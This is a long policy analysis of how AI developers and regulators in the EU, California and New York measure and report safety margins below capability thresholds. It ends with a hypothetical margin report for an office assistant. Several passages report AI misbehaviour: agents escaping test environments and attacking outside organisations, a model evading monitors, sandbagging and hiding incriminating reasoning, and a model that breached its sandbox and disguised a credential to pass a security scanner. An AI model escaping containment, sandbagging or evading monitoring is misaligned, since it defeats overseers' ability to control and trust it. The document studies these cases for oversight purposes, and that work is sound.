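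The Code sets no unit, minimum size or method of calculation for safety margins. Suppose a model scores 25 points below a tier on a hacking test. Its developer allows 10 points for later gains in ability, 10 for weak elicitation and 10 for the errors it has made in similar tests. These add up to 30 points, which puts the model 5 points over the limit. If the developer instead treats the three as independent errors and takes the square root of the sum of their squares, the allowance is 17.3 points and the model is 7.7 points within the limit. Engineers had the same disagreement about drift in reactor instruments. Simple addition is safer here because the errors are probably related, since a team that fails to draw out a model's full ability today probably failed to do so in its earlier tests too.

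An allowance for safeguards is even harder to include, because a developer would measure a filter by the share of attacks it stops, not in test points. The Code also lets developers express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". A cautious developer could raise its estimate by a level to allow for uncertainty, but nobody could then say how much margin was left.

The word "appropriate" limits developers' choices somewhat, because the Code defines it as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative approach. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations in other countries. But developers can follow best practice only where companies have established one, and there is no accepted way to calculate a safety margin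 for an AI model.

There is a good case for leaving the method open. AI developers have nothing like the reactor data behind the NRC's formula, and a formula set too early could be wrong in the same way for every developer. But without a set method, the AI Office can't compare margins between companies, and a developer can choose its method after seeing which one lets its model pass.

### What the AI Office receives

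Signatories give the AI Office a *Safety and Security Framework*, which describes how the company manages risk in general, and a *Model Report*, which covers a particular model. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to include a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including details of the safety margins. The report must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

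Those conditions could be more useful than the margin itself, since they can serve as the expiry events that Yang and colleagues propose. A developer might write that its justification holds only if attackers get past its biology filter in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If testers later succeeded in 1 in 200, the justification would clearly have failed. With a condition such as "a significant change in the risk", people could dispute whether it had failed. The Code requires tiers to be measurable but does not require this of the conditions.

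The AI Office gets enough evidence to check some of the developer's reasoning. The Model Report must include all relevant test results and explain how the testers elicited the model's abilities. It must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who sees that the model failed a task because a tool was broken, for example, would have grounds to question the developer's allowance for weak elicitation.

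In the Framework, the developer must also estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions. Reactor operators similarly project when a vessel will reach its limit, but the AI forecast concerns the company's future models, so it doesn't show how long the justification for a released model will last.

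The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. It can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the developer is acting in good faith, but the developer must still provide an interim report that includes the justification and the safety margins.

The public gets much less. A signatory publishes summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive details. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. A developer can therefore follow the Code without publishing a margin.

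### When the developer must test again

Measure 1.2 requires lighter tests, which can be automated, at *trigger points* throughout a model's life. A developer can define these points by time, the amount of computing used to train or run the model, the stage of development, who has access, or what the model can use, such as tools. It might run a set of tests every month and whenever it connects the model to a new tool. These criteria could serve as measures of use, but the developer chooses them and the spacing between tests, and must justify its choices in the Framework. A bad result can lead to a full assessment.

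The developer must update the Model Report, after a full assessment, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. Measure 7.6 gives five examples of such grounds:

| Ground for an update | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| A condition named in the last report has come about | Attackers get past a filter more often than the developer said they would |
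| The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will | The developer lets the model run its own code |
| The way people use the model has changed materially, or will | Hospitals adopt a model that had mostly served programmers |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | A rival's model breaks out of a test environment |
| New findings cast doubt on the assessment | A better harness draws out much more ability |

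Together these cover most of the known ways an AI model's margin changes after release. The fourth follows the same logic as an airworthiness directive.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the assessment and the update before releasing the change. If there are other grounds for an update, it must complete both within "a reasonable amount of time" of learning of them. The developer therefore has no fixed deadline when an outsider discovers a better harness, even though people can use the harness at once. The developer must give the update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it.

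A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report
- the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month
- the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already judged acceptable

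The first exception could apply to a model whose safeguards have weakened because people have learned to get round them. The developer would then have to update the report only if it recognised that its justification had been undermined. The six-month duty also ends for a model that is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it. Aviation regulators, by contrast, ask for more inspections as an aircraft gets older.

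For the third exception, the model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from a negligible error or a small gain that doesn't materially increase the risk. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" here, without giving a figure, to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

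Developers also have to act before a risk reaches its limit. If a risk is likely to become unacceptable soon, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to take steps to keep it acceptable before going any further, such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. "Soon" is not defined, so this works as an action level only if the developer sets its own number.

### Monitoring and incidents

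Signatories must monitor their models after release. The Code's suggestions include collecting user complaints, paying people who find weaknesses, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. With both versions, evaluators can measure the model's ability and the strength of its safeguards separately. Signatories can't normally delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

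For serious incidents, the deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

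A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start the reporting period. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. The final report must cover the root cause and any connected patterns found in monitoring, such as an increase in near misses. Such an increase could show that the safety margin is shrinking, but the AI Office would learn of it only after someone had been harmed.

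Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act apply to providers of *high-risk systems*, which are products that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical care. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, following a written plan, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. Article 72 is closer to a reactor's surveillance programme, because it requires providers to look for deterioration before anyone is harmed. Neither article requires providers to report how far their system is from a limit.

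The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems such as software that ranks job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the rules took effect, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

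The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq does not list safety margins among the topics, though a question about safety could cover them. If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation of the model.

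The Commission took a harder line after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the Commission asked both companies for information about the incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated this request as the first test of the new powers.

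It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far it reaches, and that some think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

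On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The dispute matters for safety margins because signatories don't have to produce a Model Report until they put a model on the market. If the official is right, the Act can start to apply to an unreleased model when it escapes, and the AI Office may not yet have a report on the model's safety margin.

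### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, although developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the two laws, as they stood in January 2026, with the EU's rules and found the two states' provisions nearly identical.

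Both laws require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days. Developers must also publish a report before they release a new frontier model (one of the most advanced). Every quarter, they must send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

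| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Binding | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| Regular report | Model Report at release, then at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Quarterly risk summary on internal use | Quarterly risk summary on internal use |
| Recipient | European AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
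| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Safety margin | Required, in the developer's own terms | Not required | Not required |

The state laws are better on internal use, because the EU's Model Reports may reveal nothing about it until a model is released. Quarterly summaries could also show a trend. But neither state receives the test results behind these summaries, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to verify them. A developer could report every quarter that it considered the risk low while its model moved steadily closer to a threshold.

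Both laws also require developers to assess risk before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. California protects employees who report dangers, and their reports could reveal a hidden problem. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the New York law, but it requires developers to register, so the state at least knows which companies it should be watching.

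The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The government could then, in principle, measure a safety margin itself. The bill would ban developers from releasing a model without complying, but the ban would not affect a company that kept the model for its own use.

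### Small changes that add up

Under all of these rules, the developer decides when a change is large enough to matter. Kwon and Casper argue that this could let changes that add up to a large one go unreported. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it further on company data and connecting it to more internal systems. By March the model could be far more capable, but if the company had judged each change immaterial, it would have had no duty to report any of them. The quarterly summaries in California and New York would describe the model only occasionally, even though it was changing every day.

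Suppose a model is 20 points below a threshold, and each weekly update adds one point. The developer counts a change as material if it adds at least three points. No single update counts as material, but the model reaches the threshold after 20 weeks.

This can happen even if the developer is honest. If its test has 500 new questions each time and the model gets about 60 per cent right, two identical versions will differ by three points or more about a third of the time. Weekly one-point gains would be lost in this noise, but a comparison with the version from 20 weeks earlier would show the total change clearly. The choice of baseline therefore matters more than how careful the developer is with each update.

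The Code partly answers this criticism. The first exception to its six-month rule applies only if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed since the last report. The exception doesn't include the word "materially", so a developer that had made dozens of small changes to one of its most capable models could not rely on it. Developers also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. Judging every update separately and never considering the total would be hard to reconcile with that purpose.

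In the example, however, the model crosses the threshold after 20 weeks, and the next regular report might not be due until week 26. Monthly tests against the last reported version would catch the change in time, but the Code lets developers decide when to run such tests. Each new report also becomes the baseline for the next. The developer must log what it has changed, but doesn't have to show how much of the original margin remains.

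Reporting requirements are weakest for models that a company uses only internally, which are Kwon and Casper's main concern. They think the AI Act probably covers most of these models, because it applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use. But the six-month rule applies only to models on the market. For internal models, the AI Office would mainly see reports of serious incidents and the Framework, which describes the company's methods in general terms.

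Kwon and Casper recognise that a stricter rule would have drawbacks. If every small change required a full assessment, researchers could hardly experiment, and detailed reports could expose trade secrets if they leaked. For reactors, section 50.61a defines which changes are significant by reference to its limit, so operators don't decide this themselves. Regulators could write that definition only because they had already set the limit in degrees.

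Kwon and Casper discuss several options, including a continuous log of changes and test results that a regulator could inspect. An inspector could add up the changes without relying on the developer's view of each one. The regulator would need people who can understand the log. In 2025 the Code's drafters supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI.

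## What have AI developers disclosed about their safety margins?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish policies with capability thresholds, but the current versions mostly describe the gap below a threshold in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies originally included figures, which the companies later replaced with judgement. The three companies' disclosures usually show which side of a threshold a model is on, and sometimes whether a safeguard has become stronger or weaker. The European AI Office may know more, because all three have signed the Code of Practice, which requires details of their safety margins.

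### Buffers measured in computing power

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic measured its buffer in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training efficiency. If a developer triples its computing power and its training methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

Anthropic wanted its tests to warn of a threshold while a model was still a factor of six short of it in effective compute. It planned to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after three months. A model that narrowly avoided triggering the warning would therefore still be a factor of 1.5 short of the threshold at the next test.

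Such a buffer lasts less time when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a 6× buffer lasts 9.8 months, and the fourfold rule requires another test after 7.6 months. If it grows 81-fold a year, these periods shrink to 4.9 and 3.8 months, which leaves about five weeks between the test and the threshold.

Google DeepMind used the same unit in the May 2024 first version of its framework. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold growth in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to design the tests to leave an adequate "safety buffer". By the same arithmetic, that buffer would have had to exceed 6×.

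Anthropic dropped the 6× figure in October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to show exactly how large the buffer should be. From then on, staff had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold and estimate informally how further training and research would change its results. Anthropic also allowed six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

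These objections were reasonable, because a buffer in effective compute works only if dangerous ability grows in step with effective compute, and a better harness can raise a model's ability without further training. But outsiders cannot check "sufficiently far" the way they could, at least in principle, have checked a 6× buffer.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3 in February 2026. The July 2026 revision requires it to publish a *Risk Report* every three to six months on all its released models and some that it uses only internally. For each danger, the company analyses the risk that remains after its safeguards and discusses whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold. It must also describe noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the last report and how they affect overall risk. It does not have to say how far a model is from a threshold.

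Anthropic published the first of these reports in February. It is more than 100 pages long and has a redacted appendix. The policy requires an outside review of the unredacted text in only two cases. The first is when a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, asks for a review. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside reviews.

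Anthropic has also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, so a threshold worked as an acceptance limit. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it may choose to pause in others. A model can therefore cross a threshold and stay in use if Anthropic judges that the benefits justify the risk.

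One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, does include a number. It can be crossed if AI capabilities advance at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. In July 2026 the company specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revision either clarified the threshold or made it harder to cross, depending on how one read the earlier wording. Someone who compared only the conclusions of two Risk Reports could miss the change.

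### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), like some earlier versions, sets an *alert threshold* below each one. This is an action level that a model should reach early enough to warn staff that the model might pass the critical level before the next full assessment.

Suppose the critical level is 80 points on a hacking test and the alert threshold is 70. If models gain up to 8 points between assessments, a model that scores 69 will score at most 77 next time, so staff will be warned before it reaches the critical level. If the gain rises to 15 points, the same model could reach 84 without first triggering the alert. Google DeepMind would then have to lower the alert threshold to 65 or test about twice as often.

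The framework says that Google DeepMind "may" use both remedies if rapid progress makes the "safety buffer" inadequate, but it does not commit the company to using them. The company can also raise the alert threshold if a model triggers the alert but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level and that its risks are acceptable. Raising the threshold makes sense if the test has turned out to be too easy, but outsiders would need both the old and new values to tell whether the change improved the alert or only made it less sensitive. Regulators of medical devices need to see a manufacturer's earlier baselines for the same reason.

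Google DeepMind sensibly compares each new version of a model with the last one that had a full assessment, so it counts the gains from several small updates together. A new assessment is due only if the company also judges that the total gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The company acknowledges in its framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", because the science is still developing. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the updated framework an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

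In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the company's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The model had not reached the critical level, but the company thought a later version might do so within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards. The public learned which threshold the model had reached and roughly how long the remaining margin might last, but not how large that margin was.

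### OpenAI's precautionary classification

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical dangers, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to the excerpts in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model with High ability, and even during development if the model has Critical ability.

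OpenAI can also create a buffer through *precautionary classification*, which means treating a model as having reached a threshold because nobody can show that it hasn't. Suppose the threshold is 80 points, the best estimate of a model's ability is 70 and the uncertainty allowance is 15. The cautious estimate is then 85, which leaves a margin of minus 5. The stricter safeguards therefore apply, even though the model is probably below the threshold.

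This gives a developer a reason to test well, because poor tests increase the uncertainty allowance and make the restrictions apply sooner. But outsiders learn little about the model, because one that is probably 10 points below the threshold gets the same treatment as one far above it.

OpenAI took this approach with Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

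- by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and developing working ways to exploit them, without human help
- by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal

Before it had a firm finding, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new standard. Later that month, it reported that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI had also begun to rewrite its Preparedness Framework.

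On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to be placed at that level. OpenAI began releasing it two days later with stronger safeguards.

Both announcements gave only a category. Astra went from possibly Critical to Critical in 25 days. OpenAI attributed this to more evidence and further tests, so the change at least partly reflected what the company had learned about the model. But Astra was still in development in August, and outsiders could not tell whether it had also become more capable. The rating of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had given little warning, because OpenAI classed that model as High, a label that covers everything from just above the High threshold to just below the Critical one.

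### Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor

Once a model has passed the highest threshold, its safety depends on its safeguards and on how it tends to behave. OpenAI disclosed more about both. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, reports that Astra was much better than Sol at resisting *jailbreaks*, attempts to get past a model's refusals. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

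However, Astra's *monitorability* had declined, meaning that OpenAI's monitors were less able to spot trouble in the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in this reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out certain acts of sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text.

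The system card, OpenAI's longer document on the model, called the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a news site, reported that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for controlling its own reasoning, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol, and described the rise as an improvement. But a higher score is worse for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning, because a model that can control what it writes can leave out what the monitor is looking for.

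OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But if the system that flagged violations relied partly on the model's written reasoning, some of the decrease could be due to Astra revealing less in that reasoning.

The public therefore learned which way monitorability changed and, for one part of it, by how much. To turn this into a safety margin, OpenAI would have to set a level below which monitoring is too weak to rely on. It proposed something similar on 30 November. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, OpenAI wants leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would have to show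 that they could monitor their systems well enough.

OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for AI, and published figures for its own models. A shared scale would make companies easier to compare. But two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in their ability to hack, and OpenAI accepts that an intelligence score does not show whether people can control a system.

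### What internal use revealed

Thresholds and alerts help only with dangers that developers know how to test for. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI described a long-running model whose unwanted behaviour its pre-release tests had missed. The model once spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment so that it could publish results on a public website, although its instructions were to post them only inside the company. Another time, it disguised a password-like credential to get past a security scanner.

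During the pause in internal use, OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests. It found that when the model did better on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence that tests based on real failures are a useful measure of safety. For several weeks after restoring limited access, the company saw no serious evasion of the safeguards.

The evidence for restarting was limited. OpenAI's replay covered only a small set of situations, and it reported that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" without giving a rate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the model would not necessarily misbehave in the same way each time. If the model doesn't misbehave during a replay, that replay doesn't test the monitor.

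OpenAI also decided for itself when to restart, and told the public several weeks later. After the 2021 accident at NIST, by contrast, the reactor stayed shut until the NRC had reviewed the causes and authorised a restart. OpenAI did publish an account of what happened during internal use, though it had no general duty to, and other developers can now test for the same failures.

### Why developers prefer words to numbers

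Developers mainly argue that numbers go out of date. Anthropic found that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, and that a fixed test could miss new dangers or give warnings too early. In a policy quoted by METR, Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they can be applied flexibly to different models while understanding of the risks is still developing. Some companies also withhold details for security. Meta, for example, does not publish a full breakdown of how its threat scenarios could unfold, because this might help an attacker.

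These are good reasons not to fix one formula for years, but weaker reasons to withhold a current estimate and its uncertainty, because a developer could revise the estimate whenever its tests improved. Anthropic also recognises a drawback of relying on arguments instead of set tests, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

The law may also encourage vagueness. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer of its own published framework. A violation is easier to show if the framework promises a buffer of a particular size than if it promises an adequate one.

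Numerical limits can also be poor ones. The Future of Life Institute found that, under xAI's August 2025 policy, the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. An outsider could calculate a margin from either limit. But a model that was dishonest 49 per cent of the time would meet the second, and xAI had not linked the limits to particular dangers or safeguards.

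### Independent assessments

Three outside groups compared the companies' policies before Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted their current versions. METR's comparison, from December 2025, records which common elements appear in 12 companies' policies but doesn't score them. Nine policies had capability thresholds, and nine specified when or how often the company would test its models. Only seven committed companies to eliciting their models' full capabilities, and a company that doesn't do this is likely to overestimate its safety margin.

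The Future of Life Institute compared the policies of eight companies with the EU Code. It found no published framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds, but most were qualitative. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the institute found no clear link between the thresholds and particular tests or figures. The comparison describes the policies but does not score them numerically.

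*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the industry's best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

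| Part of the framework | Median score | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Thresholds and safety margins belong in the last row of the table. Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying one another, but a company that adopted all of their best ideas would still score only 39 per cent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods still being developed. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance.

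The two December studies reached different results on governance mostly because SaferAI looked for more detail. METR found commitments on accountability in all 12 policies, counting any policy that set out some form of oversight. SaferAI looked for specific arrangements, such as internal audits, on which seven of the 12 companies scored zero, and the median governance score in its study was 20 per cent.

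Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. They caution that their scoring involved subjective judgement and covered what companies had written, not what they did. A company's score therefore depends on how much it promised and how clearly, which may not match how careful it is in practice.

Outsiders need access to companies' systems to find out what the companies do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would begin independent evaluations of OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The assessors get a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises, and the arrangements include rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had said that it would need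 such deep access to tell a safer model from one that was better at hiding its failures.

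## What would a report on an AI model's changing margin contain, and would it work?

A developer could already write a useful margin report for a narrow failure that testers can count. Between them, reactor operators, airlines, banks and AI researchers use every part the report would need. Such a report would work much less well for deliberate attacks and dangerous abilities. The form described here combines the existing parts as an illustration. It is not a standard, and no regulator or developer has adopted it.

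### The parts of the report

The example is a hypothetical office assistant that answers email and keeps notes about the people it deals with. The failure measured is a leak, meaning that the assistant gives someone private details about another person. Leaks from stored notes are convenient because researchers have measured them better than most changes in AI systems. For each report, the developer tests the assistant on 2,000 deliberately difficult tasks. The acceptance limit is a leak in 1 per cent of them.

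The closest existing template for AI is the sketch of a safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). It starts with an exact description of the system, including its training, its safeguards and who has access. It then includes buffers for a year of expected improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for further training using about a tenth of the original computing power. The developer must prepare a new safety case if changes exceed either buffer.

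| Part | Entry for the assistant at release | Where the practice comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Failure and acceptance limit | Leaks in 1% of test tasks | Limits fixed in advance in US reactor licences |
| Exact configuration | Model version, instructions, memory design, filters and tools, all dated | Buhl and colleagues |
| Measure of use | Length of the notes stored for each account | Neutron dose for reactor vessels, flight cycles for aircraft |
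| Estimate and uncertainty allowance | 0.20% plus 0.26 points | The NRC's embrittlement formula |
| Predicted change | A rise to 0.25% once accounts hold 20,000 tokens of notes | Projections of embrittlement to the end of a reactor's licence |
| Next test | In three months, or before any new tool or model version | Schedules for testing vessel steel, trigger points in the EU Code |
| Action level | Remaining margin below 0.30 points | Engine shutdown rates for twin-engine aircraft |
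| Range of the evidence | Office email in English, the listed tools, up to 20,000 tokens of notes | The limit of validity for aircraft |

The developer would get the predicted change by testing copies of the model whose memories it had filled with invented notes. Under the last row, the developer could not apply the result to accounts with 50,000 tokens of notes, which nobody has tested.

### Three reports on the same assistant

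Three months after release, the developer gives the assistant a tool that searches old files, and tests the assistant again. Later the developer adds a monitor that checks retrieved notes before the assistant replies.

| | At release | After the search tool | After the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks in 2,000 tasks | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Best estimate | 0.20% | 0.45% | 0.15% |
| Uncertainty allowance | 0.26 points | 0.33 points | 0.24 points |
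| Upper bound (95%) | 0.46% | 0.78% | 0.39% |
| Remaining margin | 0.54 points | 0.22 points | 0.61 points |

The second result is within the acceptance limit but below the action level, so the developer must file a report and restrict the assistant. The developer might switch off the search tool for accounts with long notes until it finds the cause.

Nine leaks do not prove that the tool did any harm. If the true rate were the same in both tests, at least nine of the 13 leaks would fall in the second one about 13 per cent of the time. The result is also worse than the developer predicted, since a rate of 0.25 per cent should produce five leaks and would produce nine or more about 7 per cent of the time. An action level avoids an argument about whether that evidence is strong enough, because the developer agreed beforehand to act on a number.

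In this test, eight leaks would cross the action level and 13 would use up the whole margin. An assistant whose true leak rate had stayed at 0.20 per cent would have eight or more leaks in about 5 per cent of tests, so some restrictions would be unnecessary. If the true rate had risen to 0.45 per cent, a single test would cross the action level about two times in three.

OpenAI already uses a rule of this type for its internal monitoring, under which doubt leads to a pause, as in the example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert suggests a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

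With the monitor added, the margin is larger than at release, but three leaks and four leaks are practically the same result. The developer can fairly claim to have restored the margin, though it has no evidence that the assistant is safer than it was at release.

### Which earlier version to compare with

Suppose the developer had made three small updates instead of adding the search tool, and the tests after each update had found five, six and seven leaks in turn. The remaining margin would fall from 0.54 points to 0.48, 0.41 and then 0.34. A rule that requires the developer to explain any fall of 0.15 points or more since the previous version would never apply, because no single update lowers the margin by more than 0.07 points. If the rule measured the fall since release instead, it would apply after the third update, when the total fall reaches 0.20 points.

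With so few leaks, even that fall could easily be due to chance. Ten times as many tasks would make the advantage of comparing against the release baseline much clearer. If successive tests of 20,000 tasks found 40, 50, 60 and 70 leaks, chance would produce a rise as large as each single step about one time in five, but a rise as large as the one from 40 to 70 only about three times in 1,000.

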